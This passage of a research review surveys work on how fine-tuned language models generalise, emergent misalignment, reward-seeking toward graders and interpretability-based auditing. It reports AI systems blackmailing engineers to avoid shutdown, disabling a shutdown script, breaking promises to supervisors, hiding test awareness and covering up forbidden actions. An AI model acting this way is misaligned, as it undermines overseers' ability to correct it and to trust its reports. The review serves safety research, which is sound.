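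The analogy is also incomplete, because distance determines which atoms in a magnet belong in the same block, and a network has no obvious equivalent. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, including the length of text, the amount of noise and the eigenvalues of a kernel. They regard finding the right one as part of the research and do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense.

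A guarantee would also have to cover rare inputs, for which a detail that hardly matters on average could be decisive. The worst-case guarantees in the title are still a goal. Greenspan and colleagues have proposed a framework for reaching them, but researchers don't yet have a method they can apply to a language model.

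## How fine-tuned language models generalise

Compact proofs and heuristic estimates both need a precise description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the conversations people have with a chatbot. Developers make a chatbot by pretraining a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then fine-tuning it on far fewer examples of the behaviour they want. Many behaviours fit these examples equally well but differ on inputs unlike them, so the practical question is which one the model will learn.

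### Different behaviours that fit the same training data

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin, but always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both policies earn full reward on every training level, so training on more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

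Both policies also have a population risk and a generalisation gap of zero. If new levels have the coin on the left, one policy still succeeds and the other always fails. Training never produced such a level, so the total variation distance is 1 and the earlier inequality for distribution shift allows any error rate up to 100%.

If a model is fine-tuned on programming tasks, classical bounds can limit its error on new programming tasks, but two models with the same low error on those tasks could give opposite relationship advice.

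When fine-tuning data are consistent with several ways of generalising, inductive bias determines which one a model learns, and in a language model much of that bias comes from earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. They did this between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents had discussed.

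In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared more than 100 sequences of training tasks by testing the resulting reinforcement learning agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive which goal an agent pursues in a new environment. Classical bounds leave out this kind of regularity, though the finding is not yet a theory.

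### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the prompts had not asked for. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is a better guide to how common the effect was, because nobody had picked those 48 questions from a larger set.

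*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The educational control is more informative because the code had the same flaws and only the apparent reason for writing it was different.

One explanation treats the fine-tuning data as evidence about the author. Suppose a pretrained model assigns odds of 1 to 1,000 that the author of its answers is malicious, and that unexplained insecure code is ten times as likely to come from a malicious author as from a well-meaning one. Three such examples would make the odds even. If the prompt asks for flawed code for a security course, both authors are about equally likely to write it, so the odds barely change.

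This explanation accounts for the controls. Taken literally, though, it implies that after 6,000 such examples the model should be almost certain that the author is malicious, yet most of GPT-4o's answers remained acceptable. Either fine-tuning is much less efficient than Bayesian updating, or the model learned something narrower, such as malice that appears mainly in some contexts.

### How general the effect is

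Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can cause the same effect. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Turner and colleagues produced it in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers, was enough. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, such an adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

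The effect is less reliable with insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and severity was 0.67, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation in severity between models.

Smaller models can also become misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. The size at which the effect appears must therefore depend on the data.

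*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models master the insecure-code task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early can avoid the misalignment. Because a model does the task well both at that point and after further training, its performance on the task doesn't show whether it has become misaligned.

Further training can also hide misalignment without fully removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1%, but the models still occasionally gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

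A single misalignment rate can also combine different problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces the EMERGE benchmark and applies it to eight open models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. The benchmark counts misaligned behaviour only when both the prompt and the content of the behaviour fall outside the fine-tuning domain. If a model fine-tuned on insecure code answers a cooking question with insecure code, for example, that answer does not count. Two models can have equal rates and be misaligned in different ways, so a theory that predicted only the rate would not distinguish them.

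### What interpretability found inside these models

Wang and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features in models before and after fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* reports that they found "misaligned persona" features whose activation predicts and causally controls emergent misalignment. The causal finding matters more because it rests on an intervention.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to a group of directions that represented personas before fine-tuning. This fits the idea that the model revises its estimate of the text's author. It also fits a rival account, in which gradient descent changes whatever existing directions help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to control unrelated behaviour. The study covers one model, so it is not yet known how common this is.

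Other internal directions survive the fine-tuning but give only partial control. In the Llama experiment, the researchers took a direction for honesty from the original model and used it to steer the misaligned one:

| Model | Misaligned answers | Score on a test of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3% |
| After risky financial data | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| The same, steered by one method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
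| The same, steered by another | 20.8% | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than the original but removed at most about half of its misaligned answers, so dishonesty seems to be only part of the problem.

These findings explain known cases better than they predict new ones. Researchers identified the persona features by comparing existing models. To fully predict a new case, they would have to examine a model and an unfamiliar dataset before fine-tuning and work out whether the model will become misaligned, on which prompts and in what way. Conditional misalignment makes this harder, since a feature that is active only on code-like prompts could look normal on every standard question.

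*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* studied a model that browses websites and sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that do not exist. A linear probe predicted these errors before the model had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid action, the probe scored the invented one higher 80% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But steering lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the available actions, even though the failure was the same. Persona features also need to be tested under minor prompt changes.

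### Alignment training that carried over, and training that did not

Developers want a narrow set of good examples to improve a model's behaviour everywhere, which would be the opposite of emergent misalignment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that has this effect on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The others tempt it to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different datasets and averaged the rate of misconduct over the three tests:

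| Added training data | Size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI avoids the unethical action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show the same result on these tests, but the advice data resemble the tests much less. In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, while in the tests the model itself has to act. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests nearly eliminated misconduct on the tests but did not reduce misalignment on such audits.

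Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released by Anthropic, showed the same pattern. It was trained on synthetic dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model should learn why an action is right as well as which action to take. This fits the coin example. An AI that declines to blackmail an engineer might have learned to be honest in general, or only to avoid blackmail in stories about being shut down. An explanation of the decision is consistent with fewer of these possibilities. But the evidence for their conclusion is indirect. Misconduct was 19% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and 1% when they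 included it. The rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways besides their reasoning.

In a different experiment that started from a model without chat training, synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises also sped up improvement on the dilemmas, although the model never needed the tools.

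Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came from gaps in the safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat. They suggest that where this training gave no guidance, the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

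*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), which explains why Anthropic's interpretability team was changing its priorities, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues were searching for the methods that generalise best, and found that some work and others fail, while Lindsey describes what often happens. *Teaching Claude Why* contains examples of the narrowness Lindsey describes, such as the effect of the AI's name. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

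The successes are also limited to what the researchers measured. Training on advice carried over to three kinds of fictional dilemma and to an automated audit. These tests are very different from the training data, but some real situations may differ from it even more. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They also cannot fully explain why the methods work, so a developer with a new dataset still has to train a model on it to find out whether it works.

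### Models that favour their grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency "reward-seeking".

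To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in the Python language) while the developer wants ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences are the other way round. They then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

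grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. If the documents only brought comprehensions to the model's attention, both copies would use them more often and the gap would be zero. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test.

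Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, the gap changed comparatively little.

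They found a larger effect on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish its task without the tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, from about 300 attempts in each case:

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
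| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards task completion hardly changed its behaviour. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%, even though they also described OpenAI's leadership as preferring task completion. An evaluator who saw only the 9% result might have called the model honest.

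*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes two checks of the measure. The team trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the authority it was trained to please. The team also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. One had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had picked up cheating less strongly.

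The rise during o3's training could also have occurred because the model, with more experience of graders, absorbed documents about them more readily. This would widen the gap even if the model's tendency to follow graders stayed the same. The flat results for other authorities rule out a general increase in how readily the model absorbs documents, but not an increase specific to documents about graders.

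A gap also does not show why a model follows its grader. The model may value a high score for its own sake or as a way to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible as a desire for reward. These motivations could lead to different behaviour once nobody is grading.

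### A framework for how traits spread

Explanations of why reinforcement learning produces such traits have mostly been verbal. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower a trait's rate, meaning how often a model shows the trait.

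The simplest model of such a pressure is the one that biologists use for natural selection. Suppose a fraction p of a model's attempts show a trait, and that attempts with the trait earn an average reward of a, compared with b for the others. If training increases the odds of each attempt in proportion to its reward, then over a short step

change in p ∝ p(1 − p)(a − b)

With a − b = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.005 when 1% of attempts show the trait and 0.125 when half of them do. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, and one that never appears cannot spread. A trait can also spread without being rewarded directly, if it tends to occur with something that is. For example, if confident answers are correct more often, then a is greater than b for confidence, and training on correctness makes the model more confident.

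Van der Weij and colleagues predict that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that each round of training takes place in one environment and doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward there. A local trick works in only one environment, while reward-seeking works in all of them but starts out 10,000 times less likely than each trick. There are 20 rounds in total:

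| Number of environments | Doublings of each local trick | Doublings of reward-seeking | More likely at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Local trick, 10,000 times |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | Local trick, about 10 times |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | Reward-seeking, about 3 times |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | Reward-seeking, about 26 times |

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for reward-seeking to dominate. The relationship between initial rarity and required variety is roughly a power law.

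The calculation assumes that practice at reward-seeking in one environment carries over completely to the others. It applies equally to any other general strategy, including trying to do what the developers intended. Variety favours reward-seeking over that strategy only if some environments reward behaviour the developers did not want, or if reward-seeking is more common at the start. This may be why varied environments helped in *Teaching Claude Why*, where the aim was to reward harmless behaviour throughout.

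Van der Weij and colleagues report that results from several reinforcement learning set-ups and models support their framework. If the framework correctly attributes changes in a recorded run to different pressures, it could help a developer find the environment responsible for a bad trait. The prediction about varied training is a harder test of the framework, because researchers can make it before a run.

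### What outsiders can learn from finished models

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outside researchers can usually study only the finished model. They can still show that a failure exists, since one case of blackmail proves that a model can blackmail. They can also estimate failure rates for a defined set of prompts. If a model has no failures on 1,000 random prompts from that set, its failure rate there is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Neither result shows how the model behaves on other kinds of prompt.

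A good score also does not show whether a model has generalised or was trained on similar cases, and nobody can tell which without the training data. An outsider who measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate could have concluded that its alignment training generalised well, when that training had included similar dilemmas. In their own experiments, Kutasov and colleagues could rule out a related problem, exposure to the blackmail scenario during pretraining, because they chose models whose pretraining predated its publication.

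Developers also cannot tell from a finished model which part of its training caused a trait. To find out, they can repeat the training with one part removed, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the rewriting step. *Follow the Gradient* tries a method that needs less computation. It checks whether training on insecure code and training on a misaligned model's harmful answers would change the model's parameters in similar directions. Both methods require the training examples.

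Olmo 3 is thoroughly documented, and its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, so outsiders can test how that training changed it. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used Olmo 3 to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make a model measurably more reward-seeking. The difference from o3 might come from the models, the amount of training or the environments, but outsiders can examine these only for Olmo.

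Outsiders could learn more through interpretability if they have access to a model's activations. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to a model that behaves well in order to deceive. Outsiders can also read a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Activations might reveal what the written reasoning leaves out, though researchers would also have to test any such finding on new prompts.

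## Research programmes and the results that would count as progress

A developer who wants to know what a model will learn from a new dataset still has to train the model to find out. Simon and colleagues think a theory will eventually replace much of this trial and error. They call it "learning mechanics", after the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects. In training, the gradient acts as the force that moves the parameters.

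### Predicting the typical run

Simon and colleagues want to accurately predict coarse quantities, such as test loss or sharpness, in a typical training run of a network, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. A proved bound must also hold for unlucky datasets, which is one reason so many bounds are loose. An average-case prediction lacks that guarantee, but an experiment can show that it is wrong.

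Their account of the learning rate is a good example. Suppose gradient descent bounces across a valley in the loss, landing a distance δ to one side and then δ to the other. If L is the loss in the middle of the valley and S is the curvature across it, the average of the two gradients is approximately

∇L + ½δ²∇S

Apart from the bouncing, the parameters therefore move as if the loss included a penalty on curvature. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues found that a smooth path with this kind of penalty closely matched whole training runs of realistic networks, for several optimisers. The learning rate and similar settings change the penalty's form and strength. The result applies to training that uses the full dataset at every step. Engineers normally use small batches, for which theorists have comparable results only in special cases.

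Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the theory: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. They accept assumptions about a network's weights for now, but a fundamental theory must eventually derive them from a description of training. A comprehensive theory would cover training, internal representations and final weights together, though not in every detail. A useful one would reduce the need to tune training settings, help engineers design datasets and give safety research firmer foundations.

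Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and they want theorists to teach its limits along with it. Humility also requires theorists to state those limits before an experiment, because otherwise they could dismiss any failed prediction as a special case.

They also list ten open directions, which they expect such a theory to resolve within a decade:

1. Find solvable models of learning that are both deep and nonlinear.
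2. Develop a theory that can describe natural data.
3. Find out whether training minimises some measure of a function's complexity.
4. Define features formally.
5. Decide whether finite networks are approximations to infinite ones.
6. Understand all the settings that engineers now tune by hand, and eliminate them if possible.
7. Predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance.
8. Explain how curvature is related to architecture, features and generalisation.
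9. Explain why some optimisers work better than others, such as why Adam beats plain gradient descent on language models.
10. Work out in what sense differently trained networks learn similar representations.

### Objections to learning mechanics

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is relatively recent and has given theorists many new systems to study, that the field is now much larger, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This fairly answers the claim that a theory is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect one.

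A second objection is that theorists understand only very simple systems, which are far from large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that the gap is large but point to partial theories that are already useful. Their examples include rules for transferring learning rates from small models to larger ones, optimisers motivated by theory, and methods that use the tangent kernel to trace a prediction back to training examples. They also count scaling laws, although engineers get those by fitting curves. Learning-rate transfer is a stronger example because the theory came first.

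Other critics say that a model's high-level behaviour, such as its goals, is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of behaviour to psychology, and expect to need all three. They accept that their own theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Even a completely successful version might predict a network's test loss without revealing what the network had learned to do.

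They respond to calls for a theory of data instead by arguing that both are necessary. In the experiments with random labels, the same network, trained in the same way, generalised from true labels but not from random ones, so a theory that ignored the data could not predict its test error. A theory of data alone would also fail, because the network trained on flipped labels also fits the real photographs perfectly.

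### What counts as a feature

Some of these questions are narrow enough for a newcomer to start on. Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to run simple experiments often, value insight above technical difficulty, and try several problems before going deep into one.

A good definition of a feature would determine a list of features from a network and a distribution of inputs, without further choices by the researcher. It should also respect symmetry. If someone rotates a layer's activations and undoes the rotation in the next layer, the network computes the same function, so the feature directions should rotate with the activations.

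These two demands already rule out some definitions, and proving this would be a good first exercise. Suppose a definition uses only the distribution of one layer's activations, and this distribution is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Rotating the activations leaves the distribution unchanged, so by symmetry, a definition that returns one direction must also return every rotation of it. It therefore counts either every direction as a feature or none. To do better, a definition has to use something else, such as sparsity or the way later layers use the activations.

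A newcomer could train small networks on data with known features, some of them nested (every dog is an animal), and see which definitions of a feature return the right list. A theorem giving conditions under which the list is unique would settle the question, provided that researchers can check those conditions on a real network and that changing a listed feature has the predicted effect. A proof that no definition can work for the networks that training produces would also settle it.

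### What training minimises

Many results suggest that training tends to produce simple functions, but theorists have defined "simple" precisely only in special settings. The task is to find a measure of complexity by which training usually returns one of the simpler functions that fit the data.

The measure of a function's complexity must be calculable without training. Otherwise the claim that training favours simple functions could be circular. For example, if complexity were defined as minus the logarithm of how often training returns a function, training would favour simple functions by definition, and we would learn nothing from finding that it does.

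Four yes-or-no variables give 16 possible inputs. If a network trains on eight of them, 256 functions fit the training data, and they differ only on the other eight. A newcomer could train 10,000 small networks from different seeds, count how often each of the 256 functions appears, and compare the counts with candidate measures of complexity, such as the number of logic gates a function needs or the smallest weights that can produce it.

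A measure would pass if researchers fixed it in advance and it predicted the counts for new training sets and, later, the behaviour of larger networks on real data. If the same functions ranked in opposite orders under two ordinary architectures, theorists would need a separate measure for each.

### Scaling exponents before the training run

Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, α = γ/(2β), predicted the data exponent for two collections of English text, but their estimate of γ required a trained model. No method yet predicts the exponent reliably across realistic settings.

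One test that needs little compute is to apply the formula to another language or to program code, and to publish the prediction before training on different amounts of data. For example, if γ is 0.30 and β is 0.90, α should be 0.167, so ten times as much data should cut the excess loss by a factor of about 1.5.

A better test would shuffle all the sentences in a corpus, which keeps word frequencies the same but makes context from earlier sentences useless. If the growing horizon explains the power law, the original law should break down once the horizon is longer than a typical sentence, at a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues have already reached horizons of that length. If the same power law continued, something other than the horizon would have to explain it.

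To settle the matter, a theory would have to predict the exponents for both data and model size, across several kinds of text and several architectures, before anyone measured the curves.

### A model of natural data

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method generalises on arbitrary data, so networks must exploit structure shared by photographs, text and other natural data. Simon and colleagues mention several candidates, including patterns that repeat at different scales, the power law that word frequencies follow, and hierarchies of parts within parts. They also report that image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that architecture matters less than one might expect.

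The open problem is to find a random process with few parameters whose samples can stand in for real data. A newcomer could begin with artificial images that match each class of CIFAR-10 photographs only in their average and in the correlations between pairs of pixels. They would train one network on these images and another on the photographs, and regularly test both on real photographs. As long as the first network performs as well as the second, averages and pairwise correlations are enough to explain the second network's progress. Once the first falls behind, finer structure in the photographs has begun to matter.

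A full solution would be a process for generating artificial data that lets networks trained on it match the test error of networks trained on real data, including networks whose architectures were not used to design the process. A large image generator would not count, even though it might already come close, because its millions of parameters need explaining as much as the classifier's do.

### Error after the data change

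Two labelling rules can agree on every training input and disagree on every later one. If there are only two labels, any classifier's error rates on the later inputs under the two rules add up to 100%, so it gets at least half of them wrong under one of the rules. Unlabelled examples of the later inputs don't help, because they are the same under both rules.

Every useful guarantee needs an assumption about how training data relate to later data, and the question is which assumptions hold in practice and can be checked. Zhao warns, for example, that a robustness guarantee may assume a kind of attack that has little bearing on natural shifts in the data.

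Suppose a network trains on 10,000 images in which shape always determines the label and colour matches the label in all but ten. A newcomer could use the tangent kernel to predict which cue the network will follow when the two conflict, then train networks in the lazy and rich regimes and see where the prediction fails. Raising the number of exceptions to a hundred or a thousand would show how much evidence it takes to overcome a preference for colour.

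A convincing result would be a rule that predicts error rates on distribution shifts chosen by someone other than the rule's developers. For language models, this would mean predicting from an unfamiliar fine-tuning dataset whether the model will become misaligned, and on which prompts.

### Explanations with an error bound

An explanation of a network should include a limit on how wrong the explanation's predictions can be. The modular-addition network is a good starting point because it has only 12,769 inputs, so anyone can check a claimed limit by running them all. In the idealised version with five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6. If the parts the explanation omits never change a score by as much as 1.2, the network must always answer correctly. The exercise is to prove such a limit from the weights with much less computation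 than running every input.

Another experiment would start from Wu and colleagues' method, which beats sampling on networks with random weights. A newcomer could apply it repeatedly to a small network during training and record when sampling starts to beat it. They could then give the method an explanation of what the network has learned and see whether it beats sampling again. If, across many trained networks, the method beat sampling only when given an explanation, researchers would have an objective measure of how useful an explanation is.

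### How interpretability groups have responded

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team does instead. The team starts a project with a safety goal, chooses a proxy task (an objective test on current models that should track progress towards the goal), and tries the simplest methods first.

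The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In standard tests before its release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simpler direction, despite years of work on finding cleaner ones.

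The DeepMind team also criticises itself for spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing what a somewhat lower error would mean in practice. It says it learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful prompts. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

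One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They argue that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, but nobody has good evidence either way.

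A more serious difficulty is that the proxy tasks use current models, while the goals concern future ones. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, which could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss real deception. They recommend checking regularly for such failures. But whether success on a proxy carries over to future models is a question about distribution shift, so the pragmatic approach depends on a problem that theorists have not solved.

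Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the whole field to adopt a similar standard. They would judge research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability, and by whether anyone has tested those decisions. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable. They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. They do not ask every study to be immediately useful, and they credit exploratory work with inspiring several practical methods.

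Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year after DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of networks and now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, as OpenAI has reported of GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that investigators need to know why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

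*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The two train together, with a reward based on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

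This training does not directly reward a description for being true. A false description could still help the second copy, much as a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong dictionary. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post critical of the pragmatic approach, yogesh warns that such a tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already bases some monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but that they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

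Cammarata still thinks researchers can explain networks in full, and considers the outlook much better than it seemed. If a network's own neurons are understandable, researchers can study them directly, with AI agents running experiments on a scale human teams could not manage. This hope depends on disputed measurements of how many neurons have one main function. The Alignment Research Center is also still pursuing an ambitious goal, though its explanations would not have to be readable.

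These groups agree on more than their announcements suggest. The DeepMind team would welcome any complicated method, including full reverse-engineering, that verifiably beat simple ones on an important task. A full explanation of a network ought to be able to do this. If it predicted failures that ordinary probes missed on unfamiliar prompts, the pragmatists would have a reason to return to the older goal of full reverse-engineering.

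### What AI systems can contribute

Critics also ask why people should work on a theory if AI will soon develop one. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems. The second reply has been weaker since AI systems proved major mathematical results in 2026.

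Some open questions in this field are already stated exactly enough for an AI system to attempt. Garg and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the number of dimensions needed to store features in superposition differ by a factor of roughly log k, where k is the number of features active at once, and a proof could close that gap. Larsson's calculation of how noisy gradient descent moves towards simpler solutions still lacks a proof that the process converges to the limit.

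Researchers have not agreed on how to define a feature, functional complexity or similarity between representations, so there is no agreed statement to prove. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition captures what researchers wanted to know.

Faster proofs would still help, because many bad definitions have short refutations. The argument about Gaussian activations, for example, takes a few lines. Sutter and colleagues showed that causal abstraction rules out almost nothing when researchers may use any invertible map. An AI system could look for such failures as soon as somebody proposed a definition. It could also propose definitions itself and test them on thousands of small networks with known features. Researchers would then have to agree on which tests a definition must pass, which is easier than agreeing on the definition.

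A theory produced this way might be too complicated for anyone to follow. Engineers could still use its predictions if those remained accurate, as they use fitted scaling laws now. The theory would be less useful for oversight, because people would be relying on an AI system's account of how AI systems work and would need an independent way to tell when that account was no longer true.
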